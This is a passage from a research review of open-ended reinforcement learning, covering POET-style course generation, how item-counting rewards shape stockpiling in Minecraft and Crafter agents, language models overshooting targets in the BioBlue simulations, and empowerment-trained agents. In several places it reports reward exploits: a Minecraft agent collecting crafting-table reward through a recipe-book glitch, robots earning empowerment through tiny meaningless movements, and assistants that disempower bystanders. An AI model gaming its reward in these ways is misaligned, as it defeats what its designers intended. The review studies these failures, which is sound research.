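They trained ten of these generalists on POET-style courses and tested them on new ones. The walkers succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts on a standard hard course and 12 per cent on extremely challenging courses, compared with 1 and 2 per cent for two other methods of choosing courses. In a related experiment, ACCEL used less than 0.5 per cent as many simulated steps as POET.

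The generalists did poorly on six extremely challenging combinations of settings that POET had solved, but nine of the ten solved at least one of them at least once in 100 tries. The test was harder than the one POET's walkers had faced, because the obstacles moved between tries. Parker-Holder and colleagues accept that specialists may still master courses that generalists cannot, though the specialists would overfit to those courses.

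Unlike XLand, POET therefore needs only each course to have some walker that succeeds on it. Someone who wanted one capable robot from POET would still have to know which walker to pick.

### Making room for new courses

The original POET eventually runs out of new courses because it has only a few settings to vary. Enhanced POET replaces the settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The landscapes start out flat or sloping and can become more irregular as evolution adds nodes and connections to the network.

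The richer landscapes could no longer be compared using a short list of settings, so they needed a new measure of novelty. Wang and colleagues compared courses by how the walkers rank on them. The program tests all current and archived walkers on each course, clips very high and very low scores, and converts the results into ranks from −0.5 to 0.5. Two courses are far apart if the walkers rank in a different order on each.

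Suppose there are three walkers, and the third holds one leg high. This wastes energy on flat ground, so the ranks there are (0.5, 0, −0.5). A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from the flat course, however different it looks. The raised leg helps on high stumps, which reverses the order to (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and puts that course at a distance of about 1.4 from the flat one. The measure needs no information about stumps or gaps, so researchers could use it in other worlds. On the original courses, it needed 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

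The team also proposed a score, ANNECS, to check whether a run is still producing anything new. It goes up by one for each course that was neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced up to that point and that some walker later solves. Repeated or impossible challenges don't raise the score.

Over five runs, the original POET's score levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's score rose throughout its 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because the harder courses took longer to solve. The researchers expect this version to stop eventually too, once it has invented every course the walker's body can cross.

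ANNECS measures how many new courses a run solves, which is not quite the same as how many new skills it produces. Specialists fail on many courses that differ only moderately from their own, so a population of them leaves more courses to count as new. A generalist that could already cross those courses would get a lower score for the same range of abilities.

The earlier result about direct training also held in the new landscapes. The researchers picked 15 courses from early, middle and late in the runs and tried to solve them with the evolution strategy and with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Both could solve early courses but not any of the late ones. They still failed on the late courses when the researchers gradually raised the terrain from flat to its full height.

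### Changing bodies, brains and course designers

Fixed neural networks might also limit POET's walkers. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) let the networks grow during evolution. Progress with Enhanced POET's fixed network slowed after about 13,000 iterations, while their best version continued to progress steadily and produced walkers that could solve more courses. They ran each version only twice, and the growing networks used more computation.

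The walker's body is another limit. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) evolved the size of the leg segments along with the controller in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*. A controller adapts to its current body, so changing the body usually makes the walker clumsy at first, and so evolution tends to settle on one shape too early. Bodies stayed more varied under POET than on a single flat course or in a hand-made programme that rotated quickly through five courses.

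The rotating programme produced more robust walkers, which scored higher than POET's on the hardest unfamiliar courses but were slower on flat ground. An individual had to cope with all five courses to survive, which favoured careful gaits. Stensby and colleagues note that their POET runs were too short to reach difficult courses, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Their result still agrees with the other evidence that POET rewards mastery of one course more than readiness for others.

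Evolving good bodies is still difficult. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) found that evolution consistently failed to favour the bodies with the most potential. Its experiments used soft robots made of blocks on flat ground, so they don't test whether POET's changing courses would help. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes open-ended evolution of bodies, controllers and environments as a collection of emerging ideas and "not yet a unified methodology".

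More recent systems often use a language model to invent the environments. In *LLM-POET*, Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to turn descriptions such as "spiky" into terrain for soft robots. They measured how much better POET's robots did on each terrain than robots trained there directly. The average advantage was 1.11 with the language model and 0.83 with Enhanced POET's generator, but each figure had an uncertainty of 0.42, so the difference may be due to chance.

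*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several newer generators, including DE-Gen, which builds parts of a level while the agent explores it, and SimWorld Studio, which creates 3D scenes and checks them for errors in physics and appearance. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the programs that act in them. One part of the system designs levels to defeat the current programs, and another writes a program to solve each new level. The levels include mazes with locked doors, obstacle fields and simulated city traffic.

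COvolve had the same problem with specialists. The latest program often did worse on old levels, so COvolve kept the earlier programs and drew one at random for each attempt, with probabilities chosen to maximise the worst average result on any level. Suppose an old program always solves level 1 and never solves level 2, while a new one solves level 1 in 20 per cent of attempts and level 2 in 80 per cent. Using the old program in 37.5 per cent of attempts and the new one in the rest gives a 50 per cent success rate on both levels.

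This preserves old skills without combining them, since the system picks a program before the attempt begins. In a town that the driving programs had never seen, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1 and the latest program scored 0.62, though the whole process was run only twice. The mixture and the latest program both solved every new maze, but these mazes were much simpler than the ones COvolve had invented.

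Going straight to the hardest levels failed, as it did with POET. The level-writing model sometimes produced impossible levels, so the designers restricted it to ready-made functions that ensure each level is solvable. Those functions partly determine how strange the levels can get.

Evolving environments and agents together doesn't always produce specialists. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) cites an experiment in which coevolution produced more robust and general solutions than evolving agents directly in hard environments. How general the agents become probably depends on how many environments each one has to survive in, as the comparison between POET and the rotating programme suggests.

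### Stockpiling and exploits

POET's walkers can't stockpile because there is nothing to collect. They control four joints, carry no objects and start every attempt afresh. They can't save energy for later either, although wasting it lowers their score. POET does keep an archive of old courses, but its designers added this to recognise new ones.

Neither paper by Wang and colleagues reports an exploit. The reward offers few opportunities for one, since a walker gains points by moving forwards and loses them by falling or straining its motors. But the papers illustrate only some of the walkers, and a course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with enough points. A walker that did so by using a fault in the simulated physics, as creatures in other evolution experiments have, would still pass.

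Moving POET to another world can let agents exploit the reward. In the dungeon game that Dharna and colleagues used, the agent has to take a key to a door, but it also earns points for killing monsters and can score more by hunting them than by winning. Their program trains agents on points but selects levels by whether they can be won, keeping only those that a planning program can win and a random player can't. Their software includes a reward that matches the task better, but it is off by default.

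## How the way a reward counts items affects stockpiling

Many agents in Minecraft and Crafter learn from rewards for obtaining items. Their incentive to stockpile depends first on whether the reward counts every unit, only the first item of each kind, or every unit up to a limit.

### An example with logs

Suppose an agent has 60 steps, and it takes 3 steps to cut a log and 2 to craft something. An agent that only cuts wood gets 20 logs. Another agent cuts three logs, turns them all into planks, and makes a crafting table, some sticks and a wooden pickaxe. This takes 17 steps (9 for cutting and 8 for crafting) and leaves time to cut 14 more logs, so it cuts 17 logs in total.

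| What earns a point | Agent that only cuts wood | Agent that makes a pickaxe first |
|---|---|---|
| Every log cut | 20 | 17 |
| The first item of each kind | 1 | 5 |
| Up to four logs, and the first of every other kind | 4 | 8 |

If the rule rewards every log, the agent that never makes a tool scores higher. Under the other two rules, the agent that makes tools scores higher because it also gets points for planks, a crafting table, sticks and a pickaxe.

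The definition of stockpiling does not fit the woodcutter well. The agent's task is to collect as many logs as possible, so it can never collect more than the task needs, even though it never crafts and has no use for the logs. The pile of logs is evidence only that the agent learned the task its designers chose.

A limit removes the reward for extra logs but doesn't penalize collecting them. Under the first-item rule, the toolmaker earns nothing for its last 14 logs, so it would still score 5 if it stood still instead of collecting them. In a longer episode, it would do better to work on the next tool, because each unnecessary log delays that tool and discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

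Stockpiling also depends on whether the reward counts the logs an agent receives or the logs it holds. Suppose the agent earns a point whenever a log enters its inventory, and dropping a log and picking it up again takes 2 steps. It could cut one log, then drop it and pick it up 28 times, earning 29 points without building a stockpile. Rewarding the agent only when it holds more logs than ever before would prevent this exploit.

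### The rules in real systems

The rule for counting items varies widely within MineRL, a set of Minecraft environments for training and competitions. In its Treechop task, described in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the agent earns a point for each unit of wood until it has 64. A successful agent therefore finishes, as the designers intended, with more than twenty times the wood it would need for a diamond.

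MineRL's longer tasks normally reward only the first item of each kind, but *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) also describes a "Dense" version that rewards every item the agent receives. In the usual list of rewards, a log is worth 1 point and a stick 4. If the Dense version used the same values, one log would provide enough planks for two batches of sticks, worth at least 8 points. An agent could then increase its reward by making far more sticks than it could use, though this is a prediction from the point values and not a reported behaviour.

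*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) used a threshold instead, rewarding the agent for each needed item until it had the required amount, to help it learn. Under the first-item rule, an untrained agent gets no signal that a second and third cobblestone are worth having until it has made a stone pickaxe.

Crafter rewards an agent only the first time it completes each achievement, although Hafner notes that agents must repeat several of the early tasks to make progress. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a similar rule for DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer that learned to find diamonds from scratch. The agent receives +1 for each of twelve items from log to diamond, once per episode. MineRL gives larger rewards for later items, but Dreamer's designers made all the rewards equal so that the total would be easy to interpret.

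Under this rule, DreamerV3 is rewarded only for its first cobblestone, but it needs eleven to make its pickaxe and furnace. It collects the other ten only because they lead to later rewards. If such an agent regularly collected forty, the surplus would be more informative about stockpiling than Treechop's 64 logs, because the extra cobblestones would neither be rewarded nor be needed for a later reward.

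OpenAI's VPT uses the most detailed limits. Its network first learned to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, and reinforcement learning then trained it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) lists a reward for each item and the maximum quantity rewarded, including 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table and 11 cobblestones. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no maximum.

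Dreamer 4's designers set quantities in its instructions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on recordings of human play, without letting it play the real game. It learned 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace, with a reward only for success. During testing, the agent received tasks from a fixed list that set their order and how many times to do each, starting with 10 logs and 20 planks.

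Dreamer 4's list has the agent make three crafting tables so that it doesn't have to carry one around. The tables, sticks and wooden pickaxe take 21 planks, which requires six logs. The other four logs are a small reserve, partly for fuel, so finding them in the agent's inventory would not be evidence of its preferences. The last item on the list is to mine diamonds without limit.

More recent systems also use limits. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three language models to share control of one Minecraft character and make an iron pickaxe. If n is the number of times an event has happened, r its reward and c its limit, the total reward is:

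R = Σ r × min(n, c)

For example, the first four logs earn 1 point each, and the first three cobblestones earn 4 points each. The agents can earn at most 140 points, however long they keep gathering.

The table compares these quantities with the minimum for one diamond. The Dreamer 4 figures come from instructions given during testing, while the others are limits on reward.

| System | Logs | Cobblestones | Diamonds |
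|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for one diamond | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VPT | 8 | 11 | No limit |
| Dreamer 4 | 10 | 11 | No limit |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No reward |

The number of items that earn an agent reward doesn't reliably match the number it needs. Xu and colleagues' agents stop earning reward for cobblestone after the third piece, but they need eight more to make a furnace.

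The agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* is scored on milestones and is also advised against unnecessary gathering. Its prompt advises it to take whatever milestones are within reach and notes that a furnace needs only eight cobblestones. The prompt also includes a count of turns since anything changed, which any change in the inventory resets. Collecting an extra wood log therefore resets the count but doesn't raise the score.

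### Why the designers set limits

VPT's designers drew up the list of rewarded items by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, adding whatever each recipe required. They then allowed for extras they thought a human player would want. Five logs are enough to make everything on the list, but VPT rewards up to eight so that the agent has some spare for fuel, sticks or another crafting table.

The designers also divided each item's reward by its maximum quantity, so all 20 planks earn 1 point, the same as one crafting table. If each plank had earned a full point, the agent might have concentrated on planks and neglected the table. This is the closest they come to describing a stockpiling problem, but they present it as a risk and don't report seeing it.

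They explain that the quantities came from human expectations, not from watching how a trained agent behaves. The limits were therefore not added to fix an agent that had gathered, dropped or re-crafted items in loops. Xu and colleagues give no reason for their limits.

The accounts of Crafter, VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 don't describe such loops. This is weak evidence that loops wouldn't occur, because none of the accounts compares the same agent with and without limits. VPT's early experiments gave every item the same total reward, but still divided it by quantity.

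A limit also restricts how much reward an agent can gain from a flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that used a recipe-book glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table without making a working one. Under VPT's limit of one table, an agent could gain reward this way only once per episode.

VPT's reward for diamonds was deliberately unlimited so that the agent would continue after making its first diamond pickaxe. Three more diamonds and another pickaxe would earn it 16 points, even though one pickaxe is enough for most purposes. This reward favours stockpiling, but the agent seldom had a chance to stockpile. It found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent of its hour-long test episodes.

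### What the researchers counted

None of these papers measures how many surplus items its agents held. The closest evidence is a remark that VPT's agent rarely collected the extra logs, although it could earn an eighth of a point for each.

VPT did count materials in another experiment, which used no reward. It trained a version of the network to respond to sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood", and recorded what the agent collected in five minutes, over 1,000 episodes for each sentence. The agent collected more wood, seeds or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. When told to collect wood or seeds, it also picked up slightly more dirt, probably because it missed its target and hit the ground. VPT didn't compare these amounts with what the agent could use.

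Xu and colleagues include one inventory in their example prompts, from decision 102 of 120. The agent has mined 5 logs and 14 stones and has a furnace and a stone pickaxe. It has one plank and one cobblestone left, and lacks the sticks for an iron pickaxe. This agent is short of wood rather than stockpiling it, but one inventory is not enough to tell what is typical.

Stockpiling would be fairly easy to measure properly in Crafter, because researchers can read the exact inventory at every step. They could train the same agent under all three counting rules and compare the surpluses. Hafner also recorded 100 episodes played by five human experts, which would provide a baseline for a sensible reserve.

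### Language models that pass their targets

Language models can accumulate far too much of something even when their score penalises it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in four text-only simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, it received the current amounts, a separate score for each goal and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers.

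In the simplest simulation, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. The model chose how much to consume, which raised the level, and random changes lowered it by an average of one unit per step. Consuming a unit earned 1 point, but if the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

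With two such quantities, both models often controlled one and let the other grow unchecked. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second resource from 15 units to 20, then 25, and continued with a few interruptions until it was consuming 320 units by step 98. The level was then more than 10,000 above its target of 100. The model earned 320 points for that consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the excess. In another trial, it behaved sensibly for 41 steps before the second quantity began to climb.

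Another simulation had no upper target, but each additional unit of a resource was worth less than the last. The model could collect ten units per step, divided between two resources, and it lost points if their totals were uneven. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a reasonable balance, then put all ten units into the first resource from step 11. It finished with 1,076 units of the first resource and 154 of the second. At the last step, its ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 if it had collected the second resource instead. A hint to balance the totals improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

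The fourth simulation involved harvesting potatoes, which grew back faster when more were left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, but GPT-4o mini took too few. In one trial, GPT-4o mini repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and then 4 potatoes from a full stock of 20, although it could have taken 5 every time and the stock would still have been back at 20 by the next step.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give failure rates. They describe the problems as systematic and publish the logs, but the trials in the paper were chosen to illustrate failures. They also report that some trials succeeded from start to finish.

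It isn't clear why the models failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying the pattern of its own recent answers, or fall back on maximising when it is uncertain. The steady increases of five units and the potato cycle both look like copying. Running the same simulations without the history would help test this, since the current amounts are enough to choose a good action.

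These simulations are very simple, with no world to explore or skills to accumulate. They show that a language model can lose track of a target over a long run, which could also happen to a Minecraft agent built on a language model. They don't show that learning more skills makes this more likely, or that current models would still fail.

### Whether a limit hides a tendency

A critic could argue that we can't tell whether agents with limited rewards are inclined to hoard. If the reward stops after eight logs, the agent may have a tendency to stockpile that doesn't appear in its behaviour.

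However, for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a limit on how many items earn reward also removes a cause of the tendency to stockpile. Training strengthens behaviour that led to reward, so if a ninth log never earned anything, either immediately or later, training didn't encourage the agent to collect it. An agent trained without the limit might gather hundreds of logs, but it would have learned a different objective, so its behaviour wouldn't be evidence that the first agent had a hidden tendency to stockpile.

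This reply is weaker when habits can come from something other than the reward. VPT and Dreamer 4 learned from human play, and their later training discouraged them from departing too far from it, so they could have inherited a player's habit of saving items for later. The models in BioBlue read their scores but weren't trained on them, so a penalty could influence them only if they took it into account. Limits on reward are also irrelevant to Voyager, because prompts and stored programs determined what the agent collected.

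Even with a limit, the agent can still gather materials to help it earn other rewards. A spare log could replace a lost crafting table, and agents rewarded for keeping many options open could have a broader reason to hold materials. VPT's agent had a practical use for spare logs and received a small reward for collecting them, yet it rarely collected any. Its episodes lasted only ten minutes, and with γ = 0.999 a reward one minute away counted for about 30 per cent of an immediate one, so a reserve had little time to become useful. The agent also learned to burn its old wooden pickaxes as fuel after it started using iron tools.

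## Agents rewarded for being able to do many things

The rewards for collecting items all applied to specific items. A reward for being able to do many things has no such limit, so it could give an agent a reason to hoard anything that keeps its options open. The most direct evidence comes from agents trained in Crafter in 2026. They gathered materials and made tools without being rewarded for either, but they also used what they gathered, and their designers had chosen to measure the agents' options by changes in the inventory.

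### Options measured in bits

Empowerment, the best-developed objective for rewarding agents that can do many things, measures how much control an agent has over its future. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) defines it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time. It depends on what the agent could do from its present state, whether or not the agent does it.

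Imagine that an agent in state s₀ picks one of its skills, Z, and follows it for a while. An observer then sees the resulting state, S₊, but not which skill the agent picked. Empowerment is the most that the observer could learn about the choice:

E(s₀) = max I(Z; S₊ | s₀) = max [ H(S₊ | s₀) − H(S₊ | Z, s₀) ]

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is high when the skills lead to many different states. The second is high when the same skill can lead to many different states, so the agent's choice of skill has less effect on the outcome. The maximum is over every set of skills the agent could have and every way of choosing among them.

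If each skill always leads to one outcome, the second entropy is zero and the formula reduces to E = log₂ N, where N is the number of different outcomes the agent can select. For example, if an agent can finish with a table, a sword, a pickaxe, a planted sapling or an untouched pile of wood, N is 5 and E is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

Another log adds to this total only if it lets the agent reach an outcome that the measure counts as different. For example, an agent that has seven logs and can use them up one at a time can finish with any number from zero to seven. The value of those logs then depends on whether the measure counts different quantities as different outcomes.

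| Logs held | Bits if every quantity counts separately | Bits if only "some" and "none" count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 |

Even when every quantity of logs counts as a separate outcome, each additional bit of reward takes twice as many extra logs as the one before. An agent that earns a point for every log it cuts gets the same reward for each one.

Researchers tried empowerment in a Minecraft-inspired block world long before they could train large networks on it. Salge and colleagues gave the same objective to agents with different abilities, and each reshaped the world in a way that suited its body. In a world with hazards, the agent acted to protect itself and to make more of the world accessible. In the version described in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), the agent had little chance to hoard because its inventory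 held one block.

### Learning skills and finding places to use them

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a world as large as Crafter, because it requires finding the best set of skills for every state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it using *unsupervised skill discovery*, a family of methods that train a network to behave in many distinguishable ways without a task reward. *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) had already used empowerment as the objective for learning skills.

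Having many skills is different from being in a good place to use them. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, a companion paper by an overlapping team, illustrate the difference with a hiker. The hiker gains options by climbing to a peak where many trails begin, and uses them by walking down one. SEE, the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trains one policy to reach places with many options and another to use those options.

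The skill policy receives a list of random numbers that represents a skill. A classifier then uses the starting state and a later state to predict which skill the agent was following. The policy earns more reward when the classifier identifies the skill with more confidence, so the policy learns to make different skills lead to different places.

With five equally likely skills and five distinct outcomes, a perfect classifier scores log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, every time. If two of the skills lead to the same outcome, the classifier can only guess between them, and its average score falls to 1.9 bits. The average score from a given state therefore estimates the agent's empowerment there. In theory it is an underestimate, because the agent may not have found the best skills.

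The other policy, which I'll call the positioning policy, receives this estimate as its reward at every step. It learns to reach states from which many skills work. In Crafter, it controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over for up to 900 more.

In experiments with simulated robots, the two policies took on different roles. In one experiment, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When the measure included all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, the positioning policy moved the robot to the centre and kept it there, and the skills made it run off in different directions. When the measure included only the ball's position, the positioning policy moved the robot to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions.

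Ji and colleagues also trained both policies from the same starting point, so the skills no longer began where the positioning policy had taken the robot. The skills were still meaningful, but the positioning policy no longer reached the centre of the arena. In a similar test with a robot arm, it didn't reliably reach the blocks it was supposed to control.

### What the agents did in Crafter

SEE's agents unlocked 7 to 8 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps of training, although they were not rewarded for achievements. Ji and colleagues trained five agents with different random seeds and tested each in 128 new worlds. The best earlier method without a task reward unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training, a figure Ji and colleagues took from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

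That comparison slightly favours SEE, because the official step count excludes the simulation used to train its classifier. SEE copied states from the game and tried further skills from them, which took about 0.9 extra simulated steps for every counted step.

In one published episode, the positioning policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Ji and colleagues then ran several skills from that same point. Across these runs, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, defeated an enemy, and slept and woke up.

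Agents also dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, when enemies appeared at night, they used plants and crafting tables to build what Ji and colleagues call a house. Each of the main illustrations comes from a single seed. Ji and colleagues also show selected episodes of building from the other four seeds, so the behaviour wasn't peculiar to one agent. But they don't report how often the agents built or whether the structures kept them alive.

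The choice of what to measure may help explain the houses. In Crafter, SEE measured outcomes only by the agent's inventory, represented as 12 numbers, probably one for each of the six materials and six tools. Placing a table or a sapling changes the inventory, so an agent learning to produce many different inventories will tend to leave tables and plants around it, whether or not it needs shelter.

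Ji and colleagues did not reward the agents for controlling health, hunger or thirst, because that would also have rewarded being able to make them worse. The agents learned to survive anyway, since a dead agent can't change its inventory and staying alive was useful for nearly everything that was rewarded.

To test whether survival alone could explain the crafting, the researchers trained another agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. They give no figures for this comparison, but it suggests that tool-making was more than a by-product of avoiding death.

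Much of the agents' breadth seems to come from pushing their skills to explore early in training, so it is less clear how much maximising empowerment itself contributed. A proper estimate of empowerment includes a correction that discourages exploration, so SEE omits it for the first 30 per cent of training, then phases it in. Agents that never used the correction unlocked more than nine achievements, though their scores no longer estimated empowerment. Agents that used it from the start unlocked far fewer.

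### Whether the agents hoarded

The positioning policy collected wood, saplings and other materials, and its estimated empowerment rose during the episode. These results don't necessarily show that valuing options makes an agent acquisitive, because the measure counted only the inventory and the agent could score only by changing it. The robot's behaviour changed when the researchers counted different variables, and Crafter agents might also have gathered less if the measure had counted their position on the map.

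The agents also used what they gathered. In the published episode, the positioning policy itself turned wood into a table and a sword, and later skills made more tools. Materials that an agent collects and then uses don't count as a stockpile here. A surplus may have remained, but Ji and colleagues don't report how much the agents held when the skills began or at the end.

The settings also gave the agents little reason to save for the distant future. With γ = 0.95, SEE used outcomes an average of 20 steps after a skill began, and less than 1 per cent were more than 100 steps away. Wood that an agent couldn't use within 100 steps would hardly raise its empowerment. The positioning phase was also short, which limited how much the agent could collect before it switched to a skill.

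*The Geometry of Empowerment* describes a smaller experiment in which an agent acquired only what it could use. The agent was in a grid where a key gave access to extra areas. It fetched the key and then went to the centre of the space it could now reach. A second key would not have raised its score, because it would have opened no new areas.

This objective could still plausibly lead to hoarding. If every quantity counts as a different outcome, each extra log has some value. With a longer horizon, an agent might keep collecting logs well beyond what its skills would use, although each log would be worth less than the last.

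Researchers could test this by training SEE in Crafter with two versions of the measure, one that counts how many of each item the agent has and one that records only whether it has any, and comparing the materials left over after the skills run. If a surplus appeared only with the first version, it would be a result of how the designers counted outcomes. If it appeared with both, that would be better evidence that valuing options leads to stockpiling.

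### High scores for useless control

Agents can also raise their estimated empowerment by controlling things that hardly matter. In the robot arena, one version of SEE learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, so it scored high even though the robot barely moved. This is an exploit in the sense used here, because the designers wanted broad control but the measure gave full credit for such small differences.

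The formula allows this because it measures how many outcomes the agent can select, regardless of how far apart they are. A robot that can stop at any of 1,000 distinguishable positions within a millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can choose among five rooms has only 2.3.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in worlds with continuous positions, an agent can have unlimited empowerment even when all its skills end within an arbitrarily small distance of each other. If the reward for a later task changes smoothly with position, these skills all earn almost the same reward, so being able to choose between them is nearly useless.

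Ji and colleagues reduced the problem by adding random noise to the states before passing them to the classifier, so that it couldn't rely on differences smaller than the noise. In some tests, they also restricted which variables counted. In Crafter, they measured only the inventory and added no noise. The inventory changes in whole units, so tiny movements couldn't raise the score.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* has a more encouraging result for worlds with a finite number of states. Suppose a later task assigns a random reward to each state, without favouring any of them, and the agent picks the skill that will earn the most. The agent's expected reward then has a guaranteed minimum proportional to the empowerment of its starting state. This supports the idea that empowerment prepares an agent for unknown tasks.

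A higher minimum doesn't always mean a better result. An agent that can reach either of two outcomes with certainty from one state has 1 bit of empowerment there. If it can aim for any of three outcomes from another state and succeeds 85 per cent of the time, with its misses split evenly between the other two, it has only 0.83 bits.

Now suppose each outcome carries an independent random reward drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the best option can expect a reward of about 0.56 from the state with two outcomes and 0.66 from the state with three. An agent that maximises empowerment would still choose the state with two, so it can prefer a narrow, reliable repertoire to a broader one that would earn more reward on average.

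Empowerment can also favour control unrelated to anyone's goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) imagine a robot helping a person who has four possible goals and three moves. The robot can either give the person a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, while blocking the way to all four, or freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal.

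With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each of three moves, which allows 8³ = 512 different sequences of events, or 9 bits. With the goals available, there are only 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals on one of three moves, or never reach any. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches.

This version of empowerment counts whole sequences, but the switches also score higher, 6 bits to 2.3, if only the final state counts. A Minecraft agent with a similar objective could score well just by rearranging dirt blocks. It would be narrow by the definition used here, because its repertoire would contain many distinguishable outcomes but only one kind of activity.

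### Novelty, surprise and human play

Agents rewarded for novelty or information did little better than random play in Hafner's short Crafter runs. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared similar agents with people.

Twenty-four adults and 26 children played a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without being given a goal or shown a score. Three kinds of agent also trained for a million steps, with 13 seeds of each. NovelD earned reward for crossing from familiar into new situations, and APT earned it for reaching a wide variety of states. The third agent received Crafter's usual reward for achievements and health.

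Adults did better than NovelD and APT on every measure of exploration. The agent with the task reward also outperformed NovelD and APT on most measures, and it did about as well as adults on achievements per episode. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach a similar level.

None of these agents trained on empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues calculated it from what each player had experienced. They measured how much the next state depended on the player's action and added this up over all states. Among the human players, those with higher totals tended to have more achievements.

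This doesn't establish that people were seeking empowerment. The calculation treated the results of untried actions as random, so players who tried more things in more situations would tend to have higher totals and also find more achievements, whatever their motive.

NovelD and the task-reward agent ended with similar empowerment, so rewarding novelty didn't produce more control than rewarding a list of achievements. APT scored lowest of the three agents on every information measure, including the variety of states it visited, which its reward was meant to encourage.

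Lidayan and colleagues don't report whether players accumulated surplus materials, but they recorded the complete state of the world at every step of human play and released the data. Researchers could use it to measure how much wood people carry when nobody has given them a goal.

The method behind the earlier record of 5.5 achievements, by Mohamed and colleagues, rewards surprise differently. It rewards an agent for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict, given its present state and action. Empowerment seems to require the opposite, since a chosen skill should have a predictable result.

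In practice, both objectives can favour the same places. At a crossroads, an agent's future is unpredictable to an observer who doesn't know which way it will turn, but predictable to one who does. The objectives differ more when the uncertainty comes from the world. Some curiosity agents can get stuck watching random noise, though Mohamed and colleagues' method resists this. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* finds that agents trained on empowerment learn to ignore features they can't control.

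Adding curiosity to a task reward doesn't necessarily broaden an agent's abilities either. In *Craftax* (2024), a benchmark based on a larger version of Crafter, none of the exploration rewards improved the results, and one made them significantly worse. Probably the task reward already gave the agents enough to learn from, and the extra reward distracted them.

### When one agent's options reduce another's

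In a shared world, increasing one agent's options can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an assistant trained to maximise its user's empowerment. Earlier work, including *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), had proposed this objective because it doesn't require the assistant to work out what the user wants.

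Yang and colleagues placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with boxes that could block their way. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced its own state three steps later. They counted the bystander as *disempowered* if this influence was lower over the episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

They compared this assistant with one that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 layouts in each row.

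| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

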